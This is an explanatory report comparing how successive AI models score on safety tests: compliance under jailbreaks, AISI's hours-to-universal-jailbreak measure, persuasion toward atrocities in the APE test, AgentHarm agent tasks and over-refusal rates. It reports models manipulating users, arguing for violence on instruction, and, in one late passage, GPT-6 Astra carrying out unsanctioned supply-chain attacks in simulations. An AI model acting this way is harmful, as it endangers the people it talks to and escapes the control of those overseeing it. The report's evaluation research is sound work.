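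If the margins are 95% intervals, the 13.6-point fall from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 is about three times what chance would easily explain. The 5.8-point rise from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 is only just significant. The scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the March snapshot of Gemini 2.5 Pro are statistically indistinguishable, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's 6.8-point rise from March to June is probably real.

In spring 2025, whether OpenAI's newest model was safer than its predecessor depended on the model line. Its reasoning models did much better than its GPT models. The risk score fell by 8.6 points from o3-mini to o4-mini, with no increase in over-refusal. The fall from o1 to o3 was small enough to be due to chance, while over-refusal rose from 5.1% to 7.4%. Knight and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models' advantage may come from training them to reason about safety rules before they answer.

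Google's explanation that it had made the Gemini 2.5 models more willing to engage fits the March snapshot better than the June one. In March, over-refusal was less than half that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, with no clear increase in risk. By June, the risk score had risen and over-refusal had not fallen further, though at 1.4% it had little room to fall. Greater skill could also explain part of the June increase in risk, if the newer snapshot gave more detailed answers to the same prompts.

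### Did Claude 4 improve by refusing more?

The over-refusal scores suggest that the Claude 4 models were not more prone to refusing safe prompts than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 4 refused 5.0% of them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 4.5%, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be chance. Opus 4 refused fewer safe prompts than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also had a lower risk score. In Anthropic's own test of safe requests, both Claude 4 models refused fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

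However, the safe prompts in FORTRESS seem fairly easy. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused only 3.2% of them, compared with a somewhat inflated 88% on OR-Bench's hard set. FORTRESS can therefore rule out a broad increase in refusals but not a subtle one. Claude could have become more cautious about borderline requests, such as a detailed question from a chemist, without refusing more requests for historical accounts.

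The timing of the prompt writing may also have exaggerated the improvement. As in OpenAI's tests for Astra, the red teamers selected prompts against older models, about a fifth of them from Anthropic, and Claude 4 was not yet available. Knight and colleagues conclude that the bias is small, because open models they had not used in writing the prompts got scores in a similar range. That shows the prompts also work on other models, but they may still be a harder test for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than for its successor. The same bias would make GPT-4.1 look better than GPT-4o, because OpenAI released GPT-4.1 only four days before the writing ended, so GPT-4.1's higher risk score is more convincing.

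Claude's risk score nearly tripled between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while over-refusal fell from 21.1% to 4.5%. Anthropic had apparently made the model less cautious about this whole area. Sonnet 4 then reversed a little over half of the increase in risk score without bringing the refusals back. It was clearly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet for legitimate security work, but someone concerned only with dangerous help would have preferred the older model.

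The improvement seems to have continued. By September 2026, Scale AI had added a score of 20.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, about seven points below Opus 4. Scale AI had published half of the prompts by the time Anthropic trained Opus 4.6, so some of the improvement could come from training on them.

Making one model safer does less to stop an attacker who can choose among models. Knight and colleagues calculated a risk score of 89.0 for someone who used whichever model gave the most dangerous answer to each prompt, compared with 78.1 for DeepSeek R1, the riskiest single model in their study.

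### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. At Anthropic, Bowman and colleagues had a version of Opus 4 play the user in simulated conversations. They pooled about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with 250 longer ones. The ordinary Opus 4 then scored each conversation for cooperation with misuse, usually without any sign of which model it was scoring.

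GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, including some about terrorism and illegal drugs. In most of these cases the model complied with a plain request, although the system prompt had encouraged it to cooperate. Opus 4 failed in many of the same ways but resisted more and often gave less complete help. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Inappropriate refusals were rare, at about 4% of conversations for o3 and under 1% for Sonnet 4.

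Part of o3's good result may come from the test settings, because Bowman and colleagues ran the Claude models without extended thinking, while o3 always reasons before it answers. On FORTRESS, turning on extended thinking cut Sonnet 4's risk score from 24.4 to 18.1, close to o3's 16.0. When Bowman and colleagues used a second automated tester, which chose its own lines of attack, o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models.

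OpenAI ran its own version of StrongREJECT, with 60 questions and about 20 variants of each. It scored each model on the 10% of attempts that produced the most harmful answers. The Claude 4 models, o3 and o4-mini all resisted most of the jailbreaks, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because it gave more refusals that politely redirected the user, which the grader tended to miss. Both Claude models also failed on a few questions asked without a jailbreak.

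These findings are more credible because each company published results that did not favour its own models. Anthropic reported that o3 was at least as cautious as its best models in the main test, and OpenAI concluded that its grader had been unfair to Claude. Bowman and colleagues also tested the models under permissive system prompts, which any API customer can write but most public benchmarks leave out.

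But the exercise provides little evidence about versions. It included no Claude model older than Claude 4 and no Gemini model. Bowman and colleagues say that the absolute values of their scores aren't meaningful, because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting scenarios. They also expected such closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work, so similar figures for later versions may never exist.

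FORTRESS partly supports the ranking. It also puts o3 and Sonnet 4 ahead of Opus 4, with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 well behind, and finds that o3 refused more safe requests than Sonnet 4. The results differ on o4-mini, which did well on FORTRESS but which Bowman and colleagues group with the GPT models as more cooperative with misuse. Long conversations under a permissive system prompt may expose weaknesses that single messages do not.

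### Warnings to users in Phare

Giskard, a French company that sells software for testing AI models, publishes a benchmark called Phare. The company has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing. One part of Phare, described in Giskard's *Harmful misguidance*, tests whether a model recognises that a user is describing something dangerous and gives a suitable warning. Higher scores are better.

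| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.3% |

The two Claude models are the only pair in this list in which one directly succeeds the other. Their scores are practically equal on Phare but 25 points apart on FORTRESS. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranks first on Phare and near the bottom on FORTRESS. These results are compatible because a user who describes a risky plan is usually a danger to themselves and has no reason to disguise the request. A model can be very good at warning such users and still help someone who hides a harmful purpose. Phare's scores are therefore a poor measure of compliance with requests for weapons or fraud.

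### The same versions in different tests

| Versions | Developer's account | FORTRESS risk score | Other outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | More nuanced answers to ambiguous requests | Large rise | Phare: no change |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 | No change on direct requests, large fall under jailbreaks | Large fall | – |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | Both weaker than the reasoning models under jailbreaks | Small rise | Anthropic: both permissive |
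| Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro | More willing to engage | No clear change in March, higher by June | AIR-Bench: less safe on system and operational risks |

Anthropic's account of Claude 4 and FORTRESS agree on the direction of change when only jailbreak tests are compared. Between the two Sonnet models, the jailbreak success rate in Anthropic's tests fell by 79%, while the FORTRESS risk score fell by 36%. There is no reason to expect equal reductions, because Anthropic counted a request as broken if any of many automatic jailbreaks worked, whereas FORTRESS uses one human-written message per request and gives partial scores.

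Anthropic's comments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet are harder to match with what outsiders found. Its Claude 4 card describes the change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a move away from basic refusals towards more nuanced answers. That fits the fall in over-refusal on FORTRESS, but the card does not indicate that the risk score nearly tripled. It reports that Claude 4 was much harder to jailbreak than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without noting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an unusually weak baseline on some dangerous topics.

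## Requests to persuade people of harmful things, 2025 to 2026

In most of the tests so far, the user asks a model for help doing something harmful. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which tests whether a model will try to talk the user into something harmful. By early 2026, the newest GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the worst topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied on nearly all of them in one setting.

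### How the test works

The model under test gets a system prompt telling it to convince the user of a given statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who strongly doubts the statement at first. GPT-4o also judges whether the model tried to persuade the user in each reply, and GPT-4o mini separately checks for outright refusals. Conversations last three rounds, but the main results come from the first reply.

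The 600 statements fall into six categories of 100 each. Two categories are harmless, one of plain facts and one of opinions such as cake being better than pie. Another three are controversial issues, conspiracy theories and ways around human control of AI. The last, which Kowal and colleagues call "non-controversially harmful", contains statements that the user should commit physical violence, mass murder, torture, human trafficking or the sexual abuse of children.

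The attempt rate is the share of statements on which the model tries to persuade. For plainly harmful statements, this is a compliance rate, because a model that tries to persuade is following its system prompt. For controversial issues, a high rate isn't necessarily a fault, since someone preparing for a debate might want the best case for either side.

Kowal and colleagues score attempts at persuasion rather than success, because measuring success would mean trying to talk real people into these acts, and simulated users are a poor guide to how real ones would react. They also tried having the judge grade how hard a model was trying. The judge identified the intended strength of GPT-4o's replies 86% of the time when there were two levels, but only 2% of the time when there were 100. Since they score only the attempt, a weak argument counts as much as a strong one. As on HarmBench, a newer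 model therefore doesn't score worse just for being more skilled.

### What direct requests miss

GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 plainly harmful statements. When Kowal and colleagues turned the same statements into direct requests for help, the model refused all 100. Claude Opus 4 attempted persuasion on about 30% of the statements, whereas Anthropic, using a different test, had reported harmful responses to only 1.57% of direct requests.

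One possible reason is that developers have trained their models mainly to refuse users who ask for something harmful. In APE, the user objects to the harmful idea, and the instruction comes from the system prompt, where businesses normally put legitimate instructions. The reply also does not have to contain dangerous technical information.

The GPT-4o experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters, because the direct version changed both the system prompt and the request. Putting the request for persuasion in the user's own message would help separate their effects. Kowal and colleagues write that models "always refuse to assist directly" with such acts, but they report the comparison only for GPT-4o.

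### Results in 2025

| Model | Attempts on plainly harmful statements |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | near 100% |
| GPT-4o | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4 | about 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% |
| o4-mini | 0% |

The last three figures come from Inspect Evals' *APE*, a partial rerun of the test in March 2026. Inspect Evals is an open collection of AI tests published from a UK government account. The rerun's results roughly match those of Kowal and colleagues for the same models.

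Compliance fell by more than eight standard errors from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 had a slightly worse risk score on FORTRESS. OpenAI had apparently made the newer model much less willing to argue for atrocities without making it better at handling disguised requests for dangerous help.

Small differences in APE results are less reliable. Kowal and colleagues give GPT-4o's attempt rate as 59% in one part of their paper and 64% in another, and a third set of results averages 69%. When they gave the same conversations to five different judges, the rate ranged from 56% to 65%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user instead of GPT-4o, the rate ranged from 57% to 74%.

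Three of the researchers also labelled a sample of replies by hand. The judge agreed with their majority verdict on 84% of the sample and 77% of the replies on plainly harmful topics. The sample left out refusals, which are easy to recognise, and deliberately included rare cases, so the judge is probably more accurate in ordinary use.

### Three snapshots of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google changed the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro behind its API twice while Kowal and colleagues were developing APE. They tested the snapshots of 25 March, 6 May and 17 June 2025. Attempts to persuade on plainly harmful topics rose to a very high level in the May snapshot, then fell sharply in the June one. The rate fell by about 50 percentage points from May to June on both physical violence and the sexual abuse of children. Each of these groups has only about 20 statements, but a fall of 50 points would still be at least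 3.6 standard errors.

Kowal and colleagues had reported the May results to Google and take some credit for the improvement. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) write in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a post about the test, that Google quickly started work on the problem. The timing is consistent with their report having prompted the improvement, although Google may have been changing the model's safety training anyway. Any fix was narrow, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's FORTRESS risk score rose between March and June.

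A tester would have got very different results from Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and six weeks later. Some Gemini 2.5 snapshots are no longer available, so outsiders can't repeat the whole comparison.

### The 2026 follow-up

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on plainly harmful topics. The improvement probably came earlier, because preliminary tests in 2025 had also found rates near zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. That means Claude's rate fell from about 30% with Opus 4 to almost zero with Opus 4.1. Anthropic's own tests showed a much smaller change, because Opus 4 already refused nearly all direct requests.

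The two newer models may have had an advantage, because Kowal and colleagues had shared an early version of their work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and later published the test. A company could have trained on the statements or on similar ones. Google had the same opportunity, but Gemini 3 Pro did much worse.

GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 refused 15–20% of the time on conspiracy theories and undermining human control. Kowal and colleagues describe this as an improvement from about 0%, but the 0% figure doesn't hold for every older model. In the Inspect Evals rerun, OpenAI's older o4-mini attempted persuasion on only 13% of the conspiracy theories and 20% of the statements about human control. Unless GPT-5.1 often replied without trying to persuade, it was more compliant than o4-mini on these topics.

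Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade the user on about 90% of the plainly harmful statements, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 12 models in the 2025 study, only Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini had complied more often than Gemini 3 Pro. Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash complied much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, and also less often than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google's Flash line had improved since the 2.0 generation, while its Pro line had got worse since June 2025, at least in the setting that produced the 90% figure.

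### Which rate belongs to a version?

The 90% figure is for Gemini 3 Pro at low reasoning effort, a setting at which it reasons little before answering. At high effort, the rate was about 25%, ten points below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35%. That gap is about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. A fair comparison would need results for both models at matched levels of reasoning.

The wording of the system prompt matters too, but less. When Kowal and colleagues removed two sentences, one presenting the conversation as research and one urging the model to try as hard as it could, Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rate was 75%. The sentences work a little like a mild jailbreak, but most of the compliance didn't depend on them. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o's results also changed little when the prompt gave it a different role, such as a political strategist.

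The most relevant compliance rate for Gemini 3 Pro depends on who is using it. For ordinary customers, it is the rate at the default settings. For someone who wants to spread propaganda, it is the highest rate, because they can choose the settings. Low effort would probably also make mass messaging faster and cheaper. The 90% figure is therefore a reasonable warning about misuse, but on its own it is weak evidence that Google's safety training got worse between versions.

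GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 had near-zero compliance rates at both levels of reasoning effort. Kowal and colleagues conclude that Gemini's pattern doesn't generalise to these models, but extra reasoning could hardly have lowered rates that were already near zero. On FORTRESS, where Claude Sonnet 4 had more room to improve, extended thinking did lower its risk score.

### Google's tests of manipulation

Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in conversation more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade the user and when simply asked to help with a decision. This result comes from tests of propensity, one of two kinds of test in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025).

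Google's results are only loosely comparable with APE's, because Google counted manipulative tactics, whereas APE counts any attempt to persuade, including calm argument. But APE's main test can't detect the rise seen in conversations where nobody had asked for persuasion, because that test always includes a request to persuade.

The other test measured efficacy, or whether the model changed people's beliefs and behaviour. Of the 610 participants, 421 talked to a chatbot told to persuade them and 189 read flashcards as a control group. Both Gemini models had more effect than the flashcards on most measures, but the difference between the two models wasn't statistically significant. Google DeepMind reported no evidence that the increase in manipulative tactics made Gemini 3 Pro more effective.

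Kowal and colleagues interpret the same results differently, arguing that Gemini 3 Pro was most likely more effective than the older model but that Google had too few participants to establish it. The estimated odds of changing someone's beliefs were markedly higher for Gemini 3 Pro on both measures, and more than twice as high on one of them.

A simple calculation shows how little such a result can settle. Suppose the odds exactly doubled. If the difference isn't significant, the 95% interval for the ratio of the odds must include 1, meaning no change. Such intervals are normally symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so

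$$\ln 2-1.96\,SE\le 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln 2+1.96\,SE\ge \ln 4$$

The data would then be compatible with anything from no change to a fourfold increase in the odds. Kowal and colleagues are right that a non-significant result doesn't show the models were equally effective, and a higher estimate is some evidence of greater effect. But "most likely" overstates that evidence. Their argument also relies on the two belief measures, while Google separately measured whether people would donate money or sign a petition.

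*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a later Google study, reports a much larger set of experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, the experiments had 10,101 participants and showed "no clean mapping between propensity and efficacy metrics". More frequent manipulation therefore can't be taken as a sign of greater effect. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses when told to, and in 8.8% when it had a hidden goal but no such instruction.

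Another result in Google's November report seems to conflict with APE. Outside testers sent an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects including radicalisation and extremism, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful responses. The report doesn't include the rate or the testers' names. Their prompts may have been milder than APE's statements or asked for help directly. The testers also looked for "overtly harmful" responses, which may be a stricter standard than an attempt to persuade.

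Google does not seem to have replied publicly to the February 2026 findings. The closest it came was a March blog post, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, in which King (2026) notes that Google's manipulation research does not cover safeguards on dangerous topics such as terrorism and child safety, which are "tested separately". She doesn't mention FAR.AI or give any results from those tests.

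### Later models

Published APE results seem to stop with the models of late 2025. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since the three runs by Inspect Evals cost about $16 in total. However, those runs covered only the first reply, and newer models may cost more to run.

*CogManip* (2026) used an AI judge to score newer models' manipulative strategies in 1,000 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the four models with the highest scores, while GPT-5.4 was not. This suggests that Gemini remained more manipulative than GPT, but it doesn't show that Gemini would still argue for violence or child abuse.

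Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine other persuasion tests on 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol but no Gemini model. Rankings from the eight reliable tests agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.25. Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. Most refusals came on the manipulation tasks. Scoring refusals as zero, rather than excluding them, lowered agreement between the tests by about a quarter. A low score can therefore mean either that a model argued badly or that it refused, so these tests are a poor substitute for running APE on the newer versions.

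## Government testers and the effort needed to break safeguards

Compliance rates don't show how hard someone had to work to get the answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) first published such rates, but later switched to measuring how long its experts take to break a model's safeguards.

### Five unnamed models in May 2024

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, published its first technical results in May 2024. They covered five language models that major developers had already released to the public. AISI identified the models only by colour, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute declined to say whose models it had tested.

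For the safeguard tests, AISI put two sets of harmful questions to four of the models. One was HarmBench's standard behaviours, which are public. AISI developed the other and kept it private, so developers could not easily train on it. Its questions asked for harmful information that people are unlikely to need for a legitimate purpose, which should have excluded most dual-use requests.

AISI asked each model the questions directly, then again with a jailbreak prepared for that model. It developed each jailbreak on a small set of questions and tested it on different ones. An automated grader, supplemented by human experts, judged compliance. AISI counted either the first answer or the most compliant of five.

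Most of the models complied with relatively few direct requests, but the model labelled Green complied with 28% of the private questions. Data Phoenix, an AI news site, read the lowest rate on AISI's chart as 8%. Data Phoenix put the range on the private questions at 56% to 100% with a jailbreak and a single attempt. Within five attempts, every model complied at least once with almost every question. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* gives the range for five attempts as 90% to 100%.

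Repetition alone could explain most of the rise from one attempt to five. If each attempt had an independent 56% chance of success, at least one of the five would succeed about 98% of the time.

AISI also tested whether the jailbreaks made the models' answers less accurate by asking harmless questions on similar subjects with and without a jailbreak. It found no substantial drop. A model that answered a harmful question was therefore probably giving correct information, which a HarmBench compliance rate doesn't measure.

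### AgentHarm and harmful tasks with several steps

In October 2024, researchers from AISI, the security company Gray Swan AI and several universities released *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a search engine or an email account, to carry out a task in several steps. *AgentHarm* contains 110 plainly malicious tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, harassment and terrorism. In one task, the agent must find a passport forger and place an order.

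Each task comes in four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, for a total of 440. The tools are imitations that return prepared results, so the agent can't do real damage. A task requires two to eight tools, often in a particular order.

Each task has its own checklist, which determines the harm score. It might check whether the agent sent an email to the right address and whether the email asked for the right thing. An agent that completes only some of the steps gets partial credit. GPT-4o grades the few items that require understanding the text, and separately determines whether the agent refused. Each malicious task also has a harmless counterpart, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, which shows how well the agent can use the tools when it has no reason to refuse.

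These are the results on the 264 public test tasks. The last column shows how often each model refused when Andriushchenko and colleagues used the same jailbreak on every model.

| Model | Refusals, direct request | Harm score, direct request | Harm score on tasks not refused | Refusals with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 0.8% | 62.2% | 62.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 22.0% | 62.5% | 77.5% | 2.3% |
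| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 48.9% | 48.4% | 90.1% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.7% | 11.1% | 61.7% | 90.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 76.1% | 20.7% | 79.7% | 25.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.2% | 14.4% | 72.2% | 41.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 91.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 75.5% | 7.4% | 29.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69.2% | 20.7% | 65.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 15.7% | 69.5% | 3.5% |

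(The Gemini figures leave out about 16% of the tasks because of a technical fault in Google's API.)

The harm score mixes willingness with skill. If a model refuses a share $r$ of the tasks and scores $s$ on the rest, its harm score is roughly

$$h\approx(1-r)\,s$$

GPT-3.5 refused almost none of the tasks and GPT-4o refused about half, but the harm score fell only from 62.2% to 48.4% because GPT-4o was much better at the tasks it accepted. If GPT-4o had been only as skilled as GPT-3.5, it would have scored about 32%. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused slightly more often than Gemini 1.0 Pro, but its harm score was twice as high. Newer models could therefore refuse more requests and still do more damage overall.

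Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 9.1 points more of the tasks than Claude 3 Sonnet. This gap is 2.7 standard errors if all 264 tasks are counted separately, but they are variants of only 66 underlying tasks. Counting each underlying task once gives 1.3 standard errors, so the improvement could be due to chance. The gap was also 9.1 points on a separate set of 132 private tasks, which makes the improvement somewhat more believable.

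Under the jailbreak, both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused less often than their predecessors. The difference was small for Claude but very large for Gemini, whose refusal rate fell from 42.3% for 1.0 Pro to 3.5% for 1.5 Pro. If the developers had reported only direct requests, both could truthfully have claimed a small improvement. Only Claude 3 Haiku refused more often with the jailbreak than without it.

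Like OR-Bench but unlike SORRY-Bench, AgentHarm found GPT-4o more cautious than GPT-3.5, which complied with nearly every harmful request. The instructions given with the tasks probably affected the results. AgentHarm's standard system prompt tells the model to use all the necessary tools and not to ask questions. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added an instruction to refuse malicious requests, GPT-4o's refusal rate on direct requests rose from 48.9% to 82.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 85.2% to 95.1%.

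Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote some of the tasks as questions that a chatbot could answer without tools. All four models refused more of the chat versions. GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 50.0% to 72.7%, and the three Claude models' rates each rose by about seven points. The percentages are consistent with a set of 44 tasks, so the difference for each Claude model would be three tasks. Refusal training may have concentrated on chat, as they suggest, but the evidence is much stronger for GPT-4o than for Claude.

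AgentHarm keeps some tasks private, so it can be used to check whether a model was trained on the public prompts, which the Stanford leaderboards can't do. However, the public and private sets weren't equally hard. Before the benchmark was public, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of the public tasks and 73.5% of the private ones, so only a gap wider than 11.7 percentage points would suggest training on the public prompts.

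### From compliance rates to hours of expert work

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. Its main measure of safeguards is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. To count, the jailbreak must reliably extract information that breaks the company's policy and is nearly as accurate as what a similarly capable model with no safeguards would provide.

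The May 2024 results suggest a reason for the change. When every model complies with almost every question within five attempts, the attack success rate can't distinguish a poorly protected model from a slightly better protected one. By the end of 2025, AISI had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so counting broken systems would have shown no progress.

A low compliance rate on direct requests can be just as uninformative. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro found that the model refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Yet low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain, and a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged.

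To illustrate the progress it found, AISI compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older one for requests about biological misuse, using a vulnerability that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. Both jailbreaks worked about equally well once the expert had them, so only the effort had increased.

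### How much the 40-fold rise can show

The comparison has one measurement for each system, and the time to find a jailbreak depends partly on luck. Suppose that an expert had the same small chance of success in every minute of work. If two systems were equally hard to break, the probability that the second would take at least $r$ times as long as the first would be

$$P(T_2/T_1\ge r)=\frac{1}{1+r}$$

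For $r=42$, that is about 2.3%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But under the same assumption, a 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to more than 1,000, so we can be much more confident in the direction of the change than in the figure of 40. Experts try the most promising ideas first, which probably makes their times less random than this assumption implies.

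The 10 minutes also leave out the time someone else had spent discovering the vulnerability, which was already public, so the expert only had to find it and apply it. If the jailbreak for the newer system leaked and the company didn't fix the flaw, the same test might take 10 minutes on that system too. Expert time therefore depends on what is publicly known as well as on how strong the safeguards are.

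The time needed to break a model also depends on the tester's skill. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its own experts. Its experts also improve, which would make a newer system look weaker than it is. Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at AISI, called the time to break a model "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones (Davies (2025), *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI).

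### Protection varies by topic and company

Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI found much less progress elsewhere. Davies cited one model that took about five hours to break for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. He attributed the difference to companies choosing to invest in a narrow set of topics. A company may, for instance, add a separate monitoring model that detects only biological weapons content.

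AISI also suggests that topics with few legitimate uses are easier to defend, because blocking them rarely affects ordinary users. Fraud would be harder, since a request for a persuasive email is usually innocent. Even within one category, AISI found gaps where a system answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

Companies also differed widely. According to Davies, the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to break, and others took about five hours. AISI found that some very recent systems could still be broken with basic, publicly available jailbreaks. Open-weight models were especially vulnerable because users can remove the trained refusals and switch off any monitoring.

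A company's statement that its safeguards have improved could therefore be true for biology but false for most of the requests on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench. AISI has also begun to study topics outside biology in a different way. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, from early 2026, measures how much text-based models help with three complex criminal scenarios.

### Do more capable models resist attacks better?

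AISI found that general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attacks ($R^2=0.097$), although a more capable model might be expected to recognise a disguised request more easily. It measured capability by models' scores on the GPQA benchmark and resistance by the average success rate of attacks. The attacks came from a public competition AISI had run with Gray Swan AI and covered a range of malicious requests.

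Davies pointed out that more capable models tended to resist slightly better. The $R^2$ of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, which would not be statistically significant with fewer than about 40 models. The data may therefore be compatible with either no link or a moderate link between capability and resistance.

The comparison uses attack success rates across different models, not the hours AISI's experts needed or changes in any one company's models over time. Davies contrasted the weak trend with the 40-fold rise in effort to argue that companies' investment, rather than capability, has driven most of the improvement. That contrast proves little, because a difference in attack success rates and a ratio of hours are on different scales. His conclusion is still plausible, since the same model can be 30 times harder to break on one topic than on another, which its capability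 can hardly explain.

Similarly, HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues) found no correlation between model size and resistance to attack within families of open models. AISI adds that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if the company doesn't improve the defences around it, because a weaker monitoring model may fail to understand what the main model is being asked.

### Why unnamed models leave developers' claims unchecked

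AISI doesn't identify the two systems behind the 40-fold rise. They could be successive models from one company, which would strongly support that company's claim of progress. They could also be models from different companies, one poorly defended and the other well defended. The rise would then reflect a difference between companies, which according to Davies's figures can be tenfold even among their latest models.

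Without model names, outsiders can't match a result to a system card, check whether the tested version was the one on sale, or repeat the test on the next version. A company whose model took 10 minutes to break faces little public pressure to improve it, and any company can cite the general finding that safeguards are getting stronger.

AISI says it wants to describe broad trends, not compare specific models or developers. Confidentiality may also be a condition of its access, since companies work with it voluntarily. The public still benefits somewhat, because AISI reports the flaws it finds and works with developers to fix them. Davies said his team had done this for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and for Anthropic's classifiers for detecting harmful content, but he did not say how long any of them took to break.

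### The institute's findings in 2026

AISI has named models more readily when publishing capability results. In 2026 it published separate evaluations of the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It found the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards during the GPT-5.5 evaluation. The Decoder reported that this took AISI six hours and that it couldn't verify OpenAI's final fix.

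Six hours is close to the seven that the better-defended system had taken for biological requests, although the topic and queries differed. It is also far longer than the 10 minutes Davies reported for non-biological topics on another model. OpenAI may therefore have extended strong protection to cyber requests. The result shows that its safeguards could be broken, but not whether they were stronger than before, because AISI published no equivalent time for GPT-5.4 or an earlier GPT model.

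In February 2026, AISI also introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes expert hours a less stable measure of the effort needed to break safeguards. A system that once took a person seven hours to break might now take less human time but more computing, and an attacker would care about the total of both.

According to a September 2026 finding, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Nobody had asked for those attacks, so the finding concerns what the model does on its own initiative and can't confirm or contradict OpenAI's claims about harmful requests.

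### Tests by the US government

AISI's closest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI names the models it criticises, which have mostly been Chinese. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, NIST reported that the company's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models.

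TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* lists GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 as the American models in the evaluation, with compliance rates of 5–12%. These are some of the few government figures for named GPT and Claude models. They suggest that the models resisted a widely known jailbreak well in 2025. This is compatible with AISI's results, because its experts used more effort to break every system.

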